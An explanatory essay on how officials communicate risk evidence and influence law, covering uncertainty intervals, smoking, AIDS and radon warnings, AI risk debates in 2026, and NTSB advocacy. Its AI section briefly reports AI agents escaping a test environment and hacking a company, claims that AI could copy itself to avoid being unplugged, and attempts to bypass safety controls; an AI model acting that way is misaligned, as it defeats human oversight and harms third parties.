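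Then the staff use the Wilson method to work out how uncertain the rates are. The method finds the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result, which are all the rates *p* within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40) of the observed one. The 95 percent intervals are about 18 to 45 percent for the new model and 3 to 20 percent for the old one. The simplest textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. For the old model's 3 successes in 40, it would give a range of about −1 to 16 percent, which includes impossible negative rates.

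Although these intervals overlap slightly, the new model is very likely better at this task. The interval for the difference between the models, calculated separately, runs from roughly 5 to 39 percentage points. That range excludes zero but is too wide to show precisely how much better the new model is.

A journalist who divides 30 by 7.5 will conclude that the new model is "four times as dangerous". That ratio depends on only three successes by the older model. One more success would have lowered the ratio to three, and one fewer would have raised it to six. A standard calculation puts the true ratio between about 1.2 and 13.

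The ratio also depends on what the staff count. If an attacker can make five independent attempts, the new model gets in at least once about 83 percent of the time and the old one about 32 percent, so the ratio falls to 2.6. If the staff count failures instead, the new model fails only about a quarter less often than the old one. None of these figures measures danger, which also depends on who uses the model, how well real companies defend themselves, and what an intruder could do once inside.

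The range does not measure the quality of the evidence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin. The chance of heads is one half, but if the person who supplied the coin may be a trickster, you have reason to doubt that figure. Similarly, the Wilson intervals account only for luck in the 40 attempts, not for whether the simulated network resembles a real one. Running 4,000 attempts would make the intervals much narrower without making the network more realistic.

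*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people trusted information less, and used it less in their decisions, when a label marked its quality as low or uncertain. A high-quality label made little difference. Readers should rely less on weak evidence, so an official who doesn't mention the weakness because she wants to protect her influence is asking for more trust than the evidence deserves.

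Leaving out the limits of the evidence can have severe consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The intelligence assessments behind it contained warnings about the limits of the evidence, which the public version dropped or failed to make clear. The Butler Review later found no deliberate distortion, but observed that the government had wanted a document to support its policy, while the intelligence committee had meant to give a dispassionate assessment. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction.

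The staff then set out the options. The developer could release the model to everyone, let security teams use it first, or withhold it. The staff should state the drawbacks of every option, including the one they privately favour. They should also mention the benefits, because a model that can break into a network can also help a company find its own weak points.

Finally, the staff look for likely misreadings. Some readers will think that a company has a 30 percent chance of being hacked. Others will take comfort from the 28 failures, although an attacker can try again. One sentence is enough to correct each misreading. A long rebuttal of a mistake that few people would make distracts from the finding.

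### One finding, three announcements

The agency could publish its invented result as public education:

> The agency tested whether a new AI model could break into a simulated company network without human help. The model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts (30 percent), compared with 3 of 40 (7.5 percent) for an older model. With only 40 attempts each, the true success rate on this test could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent for the new model and from 3 to 20 percent for the older one. The new model is very likely better at this task, but how much better is uncertain. The agency used a single network with nobody defending it, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on real companies, and the figures do not show the chance that a company will be hacked. The failed attempts do not make the model safe, because an attacker can try again. The developer could release the model to everyone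 now, give security teams access first, or withhold it. Immediate release helps all users, including attackers. Early access gives defenders time to fix weaknesses but makes other customers wait. Withholding the model denies everyone its benefits, and attackers may find another model that can do the same.

To turn this into a recommendation, the agency keeps every word and adds a paragraph. Italics mark new text:

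> *The agency recommends that the developer give security teams access four weeks before general release. The test alone does not settle this. The agency thinks that a head start for defenders is worth a short wait for other customers, but people who need the model for other work may reasonably disagree. The agency would withdraw this advice if the new model did no better than the old one against a defended network.*

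*From perception to action in public health emergencies* advises health authorities to separate evidence from recommendations and to say what would change their advice. The added paragraph follows both principles, so readers who reject the recommendation can still use the information above it.

A campaign has to be shorter and simpler:

> *AI models are getting better at breaking into computer networks.* The newest succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, up from 3 of 40 for an older model. *Hospitals and small businesses cannot prepare overnight. The law should give security teams four weeks with every new model before its release. Support early access.*

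The campaign contains no false figures, but the agency has dropped the ranges and the fact that nobody was defending the network. It has added hospitals, though it did not test a hospital's network. It has also turned a request to one developer into a call for a law covering all of them, and it no longer mentions the customers who would have to wait. The agency could restore the caveats and still campaign for the law, but each one would weaken the message. Whoever edits the text will want to cut them, and may well suggest "four times as dangerous" for the headline.

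### A checklist for reviewers

Someone who did not work on the test should review the draft, preferably someone who disagrees with the writers about policy. The agency can also try it on a few members of the public. Kerr and colleagues asked their readers to place each nuclear text on a scale from "one-sided" to "balanced", and an agency could do the same with a draft. The reviewer can then work through these questions:

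- Does the opening say what the agency measured and what it found, before any interpretation?
- Does every percentage have a count beside it, and does the reader know what period or number of attempts it covers?
- Does the draft give benefits and harms in the same units?
- If there is a ratio, can the reader see both of the rates behind it?
- Does each important estimate have a range, a reason for the uncertainty, and a plain statement of whether the range is wide?
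- Does the draft say how good the evidence is, as well as how precise the numbers are?
- Do the options include doing nothing new, and does each have a cost?
- Can the reviewer guess which option the writers prefer? If so, they should either state the preference openly and give their reasons, or rewrite the text until the reviewer can't tell.
- What will a hurried journalist get wrong, and which sentence in the draft would correct it?
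- Is the headline still accurate for someone who reads nothing else?
- Can a test reader explain the finding and its main limitation without looking back at the page?

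## How official warnings affect public opinion and behaviour

A careful risk statement helps only if people hear it, believe it and, where they can, act to protect themselves. American officials have warned the whole country about smoking, AIDS and radon, and researchers measured at least some of the effects of each warning. All three warnings reached most adults, but beliefs changed more slowly, and large changes in behaviour took more than a warning.

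### Smoking

In January 1964 a committee advising the US surgeon general, the government's leading spokesman on health, reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Most Americans had heard of a possible link almost ten years earlier. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects polls going back to the 1940s, including one from June 1954 in which 90 percent of Americans said they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer.

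Gallup asked Americans whether they thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The share who said yes was 39 percent in 1954, 53 percent in July 1963, and 62 percent in March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. It reached 67 percent in 1969 and 81 percent in 1977.

A rise of nine points in eight months is too large to be sampling error alone, but the series had also risen by 11 points between July 1958 and June 1959, without any comparable report, and then fallen back to 50 percent. The 1964 gain lasted, so the report probably caused several points of it.

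The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* gives a larger rise in the belief that smoking causes cancer, from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. But 1958 was six years before the report and a low point in the series. The 78 percent is also well above what Gallup found a year later, so it may come from a differently worded question.

The 1964 report could still change minds because the tobacco companies had spent a decade casting doubt on the evidence. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the companies had founded a research committee in the 1950s whose scientific head publicly questioned the link with disease. The surgeon general responded by choosing members for his own committee whom people would consider unbiased, and they spent two chapters explaining their methods and their tests for cause and effect.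 They called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not say what it should be. The following year, Congress required warnings on cigarette packets.

Smoking itself fell only briefly at first. *The effects of the anti-smoking campaign on cigarette consumption* (Warner, 1977) used a statistical model of cigarette consumption before 1964 to project what later consumption would have been without the campaign. Compared with that projection, major events such as the 1964 report cut consumption per adult by 4 to 5 percent, but the effect soon wore off. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the surgeon general's 1989 report, reviewed similar studies from several countries. Most found a fall of about 3 to 8 percent in the year of a major event, though their findings differed on whether any of it was permanent.

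Repeated warnings seem to have had more effect. From 1967 to 1970, American broadcasters had to carry antismoking messages to balance cigarette advertising, and cigarette consumption fell in each of those years. Estimates of how much the messages reduced consumption range from nothing to 14 percent. One study found that they cut teenage smoking by about 5 percent in the first year but were less effective by the second. The messages largely disappeared in 1971, when a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising ended the broadcasters' duty to carry them. One economist calculated that the ban therefore increased smoking, because the messages had discouraged more smoking than the advertisements had encouraged. Other analysts found no support for this.

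Many smokers who heard the warning and worried about it switched to low-tar cigarettes instead of quitting, wrongly believing that this would protect them. Advertising that implied low-tar cigarettes were healthier helped them grow from 4 percent of the market in 1970 to 56 percent in 1981. Surveys in the 1970s found that large numbers of smokers believed some cigarettes posed little or no risk.

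In later work, summarised in *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, Warner attributed a much larger effect to the antismoking campaign as a whole. He estimated that the United States had 56 million smokers in 1985 and would have had 91 million without the campaign. A simple comparison of smoking before and after 1964 would miss some of this. Smoking among women hardly fell until the late 1970s, for example, but it had been rising fast and would probably have kept rising.

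However, the "campaign" in these estimates covers everything that followed from the science, including health charities' work, smoking restrictions, changing manners and the companies' response. The estimates also rest on many assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved. The surgeon general's report can be credited with a lasting gain in belief and a small, probably temporary fall in smoking. It also helped start the wider campaign, but no official could have produced a decline on that scale just by issuing a report.

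### AIDS

In 1987 Congress ordered the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) to send information about AIDS to every household in the country. The CDC tested several possible signers on small groups of the public. Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and President Reagan did best, and people found Koop, a doctor, more credible on medicine.

Testing and scientific review also changed the pamphlet's text. The term "bodily fluids" confused people, who wanted the pamphlet to name blood, semen and vaginal secretions. The draft included the claim that "the blood supply is safe", but the CDC's reviewers replaced this with the more exact statement that all donated blood in the country was tested for the virus.

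*"Understanding AIDS": The National AIDS Mailer* (Davis, 1991) describes how people responded after about 126 million copies of the pamphlet went out in May and June 1988. Davis worked for the CDC's AIDS information programme, so this is an agency's account of its own work, though it draws partly on outside polls. At least 60 percent of people remembered getting the pamphlet, and about 80 percent of those had read some of it, which made nearly 87 million adult readers. In one poll, 85 percent of people thought it was a good use of government money, and only 2 percent were offended by it.

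About 30 percent of readers said they had learned something new. The project cost $25.5 million, so if they were right, the government spent roughly a dollar for each person who learned something. Most of the people who reported learning something were younger adults, black readers or people who had not finished high school, and other AIDS information had often not reached these groups.

A national health survey found smaller changes across the whole population. From May–June to August, the share of adults who knew that a virus causes AIDS rose from 58 to 64 percent, and the share who knew that an infected person can look and feel healthy rose from 42 to 47 percent. The gains then seem to have stopped, because CDC figures for September show little change in general knowledge from August.

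Nobody can say how much of this the pamphlet caused. The CDC accompanied it with a press conference, media tours and about $5 million worth of free television time, and every household received it at once, leaving no comparison group. The pamphlet's effect could also be larger than it appears in the survey, since some people in the May–June sample had probably already read it.

Calls to AIDS hotlines are better evidence. Calls to the state hotlines more than doubled in the first week of June, and staff attributed 59 percent of them to the pamphlet. But only about a quarter of one percent of households contacted the national hotline, although experts had predicted that 1 to 6 percent would call or write. The CDC had made the hotline's phone number less conspicuous because it feared being overwhelmed.

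The CDC did not fully assess whether people behaved more safely, and the figures it did collect were hard to interpret. Attendance at testing and counselling clinics rose by 83 percent in June, although about half the states that reported saw no change. Visits by people with no known risk of infection rose by more than 800 percent. The agency could not tell whether a large response meant that it had informed people or frightened them unnecessarily, and officials who count only calls and visits will have the same problem.

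### Radon

When the EPA started telling the public about radon in 1985, it advised testing only for people who suspected a problem or lived in a known trouble spot. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the EPA head who had pressed for the ozone treaty, joined the surgeon general's office in urging almost every American household to test. Thomas based this advice on surveys in 17 states, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Test Homes for Radon, EPA Says*. In the seven states surveyed most recently, one home in three exceeded the EPA's recommended limit of 4 picocuries per litre of air.

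Some experts thought the advice went too far. Anthony Nero, who studied radon at a government laboratory, objected that the surveys had measured each house for only 48 hours. Radon levels rise and fall, so many of the houses that measured over the limit might have averaged below it over a year. California's health department refused to endorse the advice.

Most of the public heard the warning but took it calmly. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a Gallup poll in which 81 percent of Americans had heard or read it. Of those, 24 percent were highly concerned about their own homes, 7 percent said their household had tested, and another 30 percent planned to. Four years later, GAO's *Air Pollution* (1992) found that awareness had risen greatly but only 9 percent of homeowners surveyed had tested. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but most of the people who had planned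 to test evidently had not done so.

One reason is that people can accept that radon is dangerous without thinking they are exposed to it. In an experiment with 1,700 adults, *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023) found that information about radon made people more likely to believe it would harm them if they were exposed, but no more likely to think they were exposed. The gas has no smell or colour, and most people have lived with it for years without noticing any harm.

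Another reason is that protecting a house takes several steps. In early 1988 a Washington television station, a supermarket chain and a testing company ran a campaign that sold about 100,000 half-price radon test kits in two months. In *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation*, Doyle, McClelland and colleagues (1990) surveyed people who had returned their kits and used the answers to estimate how many of the area's single-family homes above the EPA's limit had reached each step.

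| Stage | Homes (estimate) | Share of homes above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Above the EPA's limit | 382,000 | 100% |
| Bought a test kit | 24,800 | 6.5% |
| Sent it back for analysis | 13,800 | 3.6% |
| Claimed to have reduced the radon | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Had spent money and could name the method | 1,100 | 0.3% |
| Had tested again to check | 380 | 0.1% |

These estimates are rough, and some owners may have acted later, but even if ten times as many households had bought kits, only about 1 percent of the affected homes would have reached the last stage.

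People who knew their own results did respond to the size of the danger. About 12 percent of those with moderately high readings claimed to have acted, compared with more than half of those with the highest. But many took useless measures. EPA pamphlets sent by the testing company may have encouraged them to open windows or seal a few cracks instead of hiring a contractor. Nearly a third of the households that claimed to have acted were already below the limit.

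Doyle and colleagues also telephoned 303 recent home buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, which had no radon law and had not had an intensive campaign. More than 40 percent of the homes had been tested around the time of sale, often because an estate agent had mentioned radon. Owners fixed 54 percent of the tested homes that were over the limit. The gap between these results and Washington's is very large, although the comparison is loose because home buyers in one county differ from the general public. During a sale, the buyer wants to know what is wrong with the house and the seller has a reason to pay for repairs.

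Later figures fit this explanation. In *National Radon Results*, an EPA review, Gregory and Jalbert (2004) reported that awareness of radon fell from 73 percent in 1994 to 63 percent in 1999. Over the same years, the number of homes repaired annually rose from about 29,000 to 49,000, and reached 80,000 in 2003. Gregory and Jalbert thought many people who knew of the risk were acting on it, but noted that a large share of tests accompanied home sales.

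By 2003 Americans had fixed nearly 800,000 homes and built about 1.2 million new ones with radon-resistant features. The EPA expected this work to prevent about 650 lung cancer deaths a year. The agency attributes about 21,000 deaths a year to radon. Healio's *Survey* (2024) reports that 75 percent of 1,006 respondents said they had not had their homes tested and 55 percent were not concerned.

The EPA deserves much of the credit for making an obscure gas widely known, but less for the repairs, many of which probably depended on buyers, estate agents and state rules. The official with the radon measurements might therefore protect more people by giving estate agents a good leaflet for buyers than by paying for a national advertising campaign. The results also support her case for compulsory tests before a sale, which Doyle and colleagues recommended.

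### AI in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in protest. Coxon wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had previously worked, were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". Mint reported that the post had more than 125 million views. The total later passed 150 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*.

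Other insiders gave similar warnings within days. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, said there was a "meaningful risk" that people would permanently lose control of AI very soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems share human aims, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

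The government's public message was much calmer. Asked about the warnings, President Trump told reporters, "It's going to be fine," and said he had no concerns about the pace of progress. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that the treasury secretary and the office of the national cyber director were more worried. The government had classified the details of its arrangements for overseeing new models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI), the US body that assesses them, said little in public. Readers of Coxon's post therefore had no detailed official account to compare it with.

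The post's view count is higher than the AIDS pamphlet's readership of 87 million, but the two numbers measure different things. A view may be a glance from someone scrolling past, and one person can account for many views. The readership figure is based on people telling pollsters that they had read at least some of the pamphlet. The view count also does not show whether the post made anyone more worried or changed what laws they wanted.

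People can hear a warning and think a product is harmful without believing the specific claim in the warning. In a January 1954 Gallup poll, 82 percent of respondents had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer and 70 percent thought smoking was harmful, but only 39 percent thought it was one of the causes of lung cancer. A poll that asks whether people are "concerned about AI" is similarly general. It does not show whether they expect job losses, fraud or a loss of human control, so an official who cites it as support for her own warning may be misreading it.

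### What an official can add

An official's warning is most useful when few people know of the danger, as with radon in 1985. The warning that AI might kill people has already had 150 million views, so an official would add little by repeating it. She could probably help more by assessing whether it is true, as the 1964 report did for smoking. Nearly everyone had heard by then that smoking was dangerous, but many did not know whether to believe it, and a careful assessment from a trusted body persuaded some of them.

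She could not settle the argument about AI as firmly. The 1964 committee had years of death records, including a study in which heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers. Nobody has comparable records for human extinction, so Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is a personal judgment that no test can confirm.

But people on both sides also make claims that an assessment body can check. Coxon told CBS News that nobody could simply unplug a dangerous AI, because it might have copied itself to other computers. An assessment body can test whether current models can do that, under what conditions, and how often they succeed. It can also test Trump's assurance that "we'll always have something to stop them". In July OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked a private company. An official could explain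 how the agents got out, whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, and whether other companies' models behave the same way.

She can also distinguish between dangers that people tend to confuse. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, Anthropic reported that people had tried to get round its controls to build biological weapons. That problem is different from an AI escaping its developers, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about the other. People who know only that AI is dangerous may be easily satisfied by a safety measure that addresses the wrong danger, just as smokers who knew only that cigarettes were dangerous were easily sold low-tar brands.

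More accurate information will make some people less worried, and it may not change behaviour much. A householder can test her home for radon, but she can't test an AI model or stop other people from using it. Most of what she can do about AI is political, and public worry alone does not produce laws.

Before making a statement, the official could pay for a short poll with separate questions on whether people have heard of a particular danger, whether they believe it is real, how likely they think it is, and what they think would reduce it. If most people have heard of the danger but few can name anything that would reduce it, she should focus her statement on the remedies.

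## How officials influence legislation

Even if an official persuades the public that a danger is real, sometimes only a legislature can order the remedy. An official with radon measurements, for example, can inform voters and leave them to press their representatives. She can also testify to a committee, publish a formal recommendation that sellers be required to test their houses, help legislators' staff write a bill requiring the tests, or campaign openly for the bill.

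Helping to draft legislation can be either public education or advocacy. An official who corrects a unit of measurement in someone else's bill takes no side, but one who writes a whole bill for a friendly senator to introduce is advocating out of public view.

### How far opinion moves the law

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' views on a policy had changed significantly. They then checked whether the policy had changed a year later. In about a third of the cases, it had not. In the rest, policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, which is moderately more than the half expected by chance. Agreement was more common after large changes in opinion. Some of this agreement may not be an effect of public opinion, because an event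 such as a plane crash can change the minds of voters and legislators at the same time.

Page later reached a bleaker conclusion with Martin Gilens in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covered 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. They found that the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference once they had accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted. Other political scientists reanalysed Gilens's data and found that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half the time when the two groups disagreed. The dispute about who has influence continues, but the more useful finding for an official is that policy is hard to change. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, they got it less than half the time.

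Some legislators don't know what their voters want. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending plan that the legislature was about to debate. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's 70 representatives the results for their own districts, and those representatives became more likely to vote as their constituents wished. The study covered only one vote in one small state, but the researchers measured how legislators voted, which few studies of this kind do. An official could commission a similar poll on radon tests. The lobbying bans would generally allow her to send the results because they would go to legislators and not to the public.

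In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether the public influences members of Congress on AI. He compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from members of the public with messages about AI from the two Congresses that sat between 2017 and 2020. He used statistical models to test whether a rise in public discussion predicted a later rise in discussion by federal policymakers.

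Schiff found that the public seemed to influence policymakers' discussion of AI in general. But when the messages were separated by theme, this seemed true only of AI's economic side, not of ethics. One possible reason is that legislators already had economic arguments to make and were glad of an audience for them. The method shows which group talked first, not whether one group caused the other to talk, and a legislator who posts about AI may not have done anything about it. The data also predate ChatGPT, when most voters rarely thought about AI.

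### What legislators read

Officials can also approach legislators directly. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices for their study *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received factual information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background about the think tank. Every email invited the office to a webinar on AI policy.

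Compared with the control group, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. The difference is too small to show that stories work better. Emails that stressed ethics did as well as emails that stressed economic competition. This is some evidence that ethical arguments can work, even though the Twitter study might suggest otherwise. According to Schiff and Schiff's summary for a London School of Economics blog, offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were significantly more likely to respond.

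"Engagement" here means clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. The person who did so may have been an assistant, and the measure does not show whether any legislator changed a vote. The 28 and 34 percent are relative increases, so the number of offices that responded may have been small. When the researchers later emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators, 129 offices replied. The sender was a think tank, and a government official might get more attention or more suspicion.

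The result still suggests that an official can use both facts and a story. A radon official could open with a family who found a dangerous level in a new house, then say how many houses have such levels. She should choose a typical family, since a legislator who remembers only the story will assume that other cases are like it.

Testimony has an advantage over an email because legislators have asked for it and can question the witness. It is most useful when it supplies a fact that the debate lacks. In early 2026, for example, members of Congress worried about the cost of equipping aircraft with a collision-warning system. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, testified that American Airlines had fitted more than 300 of its Airbus A321s for $50,000 each, and that private pilots could use a portable receiver costing about $400. Opponents could check both figures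 and point out that nobody had yet designed the equipment for every type of aircraft.

Officials also routinely help legislators draft bills, though this gets less notice than testimony. The law professor Christopher Walker, who studied ten US agencies for a federal advisory body in 2015, found that the agencies gave technical assistance on most bills that directly affected them. This usually means pointing out that a definition is wrong or a deadline is impossible, without supporting or opposing the bill. Legislators want the help because a badly worded law may not do what they intend. An official who gives this help only to her allies is using it to campaign.

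### When a subject acquires a party

An official's influence also depends on whether legislators have already divided by party on the issue. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined their survey of the 129 offices with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois from 2019 to 2022. Republicans and Democrats often worked together on AI then, even on regulation. Neither party was identified with the issue, few lobbyists had organised around it, and legislators tended to defer to academics and other experts whom they did not associate with a party.

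Supporters of these laws could also choose which area of policy to place them in. For example, they could present a bill on facial recognition as a matter of policing or of how a state agency buys software. The parties have fought over policing for decades, but mostly not over software purchasing. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping", because each area of policy has its own committees, experts and recurring disputes, and supporters look for the area where they will meet the least resistance.

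Cooperation became harder as AI grew more familiar. Lobbyists coordinated better, and AI became linked to issues already associated with one party or the other. Legislators who had agreed on mild measures, such as a task force, began to disagree when the next proposal placed real duties on companies. The study covered only laws that passed, so it cannot show whether failed bills had the wrong supporters or the wrong subject. Its survey respondents also chose to take part, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

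If they are right, an official should brief both parties before either has taken a position. She should also expect some of the early agreement to disappear once she recommends something costly. Classifying a bill cleverly can get it through one session, but describing a restriction on companies as a purchasing rule disguises what the bill does.

### A board with a duty to advocate

A 1974 law gave the National Transportation Safety Board the job of proposing ways to make transport safer and advocating for them, according to GAO's audit *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020). The board sends its recommendations to regulators, companies, state governments and others, none of whom have to follow them.

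The board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and they must vote on every recommendation before it is published. So when the chair argues for a recommendation, she is defending a collective decision based on a published investigation. The board also has an office for recommendations and communications, whose staff plan campaigns to win support for what the board recommends. Congress has approved this advocacy in advance, which answers much of the National Research Council's objection to advocacy by officials. But Congress has not approved each measure, and the board's members are unelected.

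The board is also unusual in not having to weigh costs. Its officials told GAO that they ask whether a measure would stop an accident from happening again, and that whoever receives the recommendation is better placed to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth the money. The board once recommended breathalysers for operators on all trains. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that they would cost about $80 million, plus $20 million a year for maintenance, and did not pursue a rule. A recommendation from the board is therefore a judgment that a measure would make transport safer, not that the country should pay for it, though the public may not notice the difference.

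By 2018 the board had issued about 15,000 recommendations to more than 2,400 recipients, and had closed 82 percent of them. The board also closes recommendations that recipients did not accept, so that figure is not a success rate. In 2011 it asked the regulator of commercial trucks to ban drivers from using both handheld and hands-free phones. The regulator banned only handheld phones, saying it lacked the evidence to go further, so the board closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action". The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, a journalistic analysis of 25 years of the board's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that almost a quarter were closed in that category or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

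Even a successful recommendation can take decades to be adopted. In 1970 the board first called for positive train control, which automatically stops a train that is about to collide or is going too fast. Congress required it in 2008, weeks after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways completed the work in 2020. Because the board had already described the remedy, legislators had something specific to require after the accident.

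### The Most Wanted List

In 1990 the board began publishing a Most Wanted List of safety improvements, with a title chosen partly to attract reporters. The 2019–2020 edition grouped 268 recommendations under ten themes, such as ending distraction and preventing drunk driving. Staff wrote a campaign plan for each theme, and each board member generally took charge of promoting two. The board also picked out 46 recommendations that it thought others could carry out within two years.

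Congress asked GAO to examine how the board chose these themes, and the auditors also looked at whether anyone found the List useful. They interviewed ten organisations that had received recommendations on the List and ten campaign groups and industry associations. None of the recipients said the List had influenced what they did. The board was already writing to them about each recommendation, so the List added no urgency. Eight said the problem was the recommendations themselves, and recipients complained that the board ignored cost, technical difficulty and politics.

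Campaign groups found it more useful. Fourteen of the 20 organisations said they could use the recommendations as evidence when promoting a programme, starting work on a rule or lobbying. One group was trying to persuade a state legislature to require devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars, and could tell legislators that the devices were on the board's List. Small groups that could not afford their own investigations relied on the board's. Agencies within the Department of Transportation also said that a recommendation could strengthen the case for a rule when the data already supported one.

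The List therefore seems to have worked mainly through people who could lobby more freely than the board. But 20 interviews with organisations that GAO did not choose at random are not enough to establish whether recommendations on the List succeeded sooner than others. By January 2020, 11 months after publication, the board had closed 35 of the List's 268 recommendations (13 percent). However, the board's guidance generally allows three to five years for action, and many of the recommendations needed separate decisions by state legislatures.

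The audit also criticised how the board explained its choices. The board said why each theme was dangerous but not why the time was right to act on it, and its records did not show why staff had preferred some themes to others. Board officials told the auditors that they did not rank dangers by deaths because the List would then have contained only road safety. That is a reasonable choice for a body that also covers ships, trains and aircraft, but it could mislead readers who took "most wanted" to mean "most deadly".

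The board retired the List at the end of 2023. Homendy said that it had served well, "especially in the days before social media", and that the board could now react faster (NTSB, 2023). On its advocacy page, the board says its efforts contributed to improvements such as child car seat laws, limits on truckers' hours and positive train control. Others also campaigned for all of these, so the page does not show how much the board contributed.

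### After the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Much of the argument that followed concerned a technology called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA already required it on most aircraft in busy airspace. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can warn a pilot of nearby traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA had never required it.

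The jet had no ADS-B In, and the helicopter was not broadcasting because the Army's policy was to keep ADS-B Out off. The board later simulated the flight with both systems working and found that the airline crew would have heard warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision (NTSB, 2026).

In July 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the ROTOR Act to require ADS-B In and restrict the military's exemptions. In October he and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed on a version that could move forward in the Senate. While the bill was waiting for a vote, somebody added Section 373, a clause on helicopter flights around Washington, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The clause appeared to tighten the rules, but it let the military grant waivers. Homendy also objected that it did not require training flights to use ADS-B Out.

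Homendy, who had worked for years on a House committee's staff before joining the board, called reporters together on 10 December. "If it sounds like I'm mad, I am mad," she said, according to NPR's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes*. She called the clause a "safety whitewash" and wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees. No legislator had consulted her during the drafting, and she did not know who had added the clause.

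Homendy's protest came too late to stop the clause. The House passed the defence bill that day by 312 votes to 112, as AIN's *National Defense Act Undermines DC Airspace Safety* (2025) reported. Cruz and Cantwell tried and failed to replace the clause with the ROTOR Act. Cruz then settled for a deal in which the Senate would pass the defence bill unchanged and vote on the ROTOR Act separately. The Senate approved the ROTOR Act unanimously. The president signed the defence bill with the clause still in it, according to Jalopnik's *After January Crash, Military Helicopters Can Once Again Fly In Washington, D.C.* Homendy's protest had helped draw attention to the clause, but removing it now depended on the ROTOR Act, which the House had not yet considered.

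### One vote short

The board adopted its final report in January 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In February the leaders of two House committees introduced the ALERT Act, a rival to the ROTOR Act. They said it "addresses all 50" of the board's recommendations. Airlines, the military and groups representing private aviation preferred it. It covered many more of the causes of the crash than the ROTOR Act, but it required the FAA to study which warning technology was best before mandating any.

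The Pentagon endorsed the ROTOR Act in December but withdrew its support the day before the House voted on it on 24 February, citing costs and security risks. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that broadcasting the positions of fighters and bombers would endanger their crews. Cruz and Cantwell answered that the bill had exceptions for certain classified flights. Before the vote, Homendy posted that the bill would have saved lives and asked, "How many more people need to die before we act?" She did not ask readers to contact Congress, so the post probably stayed within the ban on grassroots lobbying.

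KIOS's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026) reported that the House voted 264 to 133 in favor of the bill. House leaders had used a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 265, so the bill failed by one vote despite its clear majority. A group representing the victims' families asked the leaders to bring it back under a procedure that required only a majority.

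Two days later Homendy attacked the ALERT Act as "watered-down". She said that people could disagree about policy all day, but that it was misleading to describe the bill as the board's recommendations (AM 590 The Answer, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). The same day, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to the committees on behalf of the whole board, saying they could not support the bill in its current form. The board also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and the board's recommendations. Its staff had already given congressional staff a similar document as technical assistance.

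The comparison was the most useful thing the board produced in this dispute, because it let anyone check line by line a factual claim that legislators had made about the board's work. A body that had never recommended anything could publish a similar comparison for a bill that claimed to follow its findings. It is harder to defend the statement by the board's head of aviation safety that weakening the recommendations would "dishonor the lives" of the dead. That suggests bad character in people who may simply have weighed cost or military secrecy differently, and the board has no special expertise in military secrecy.

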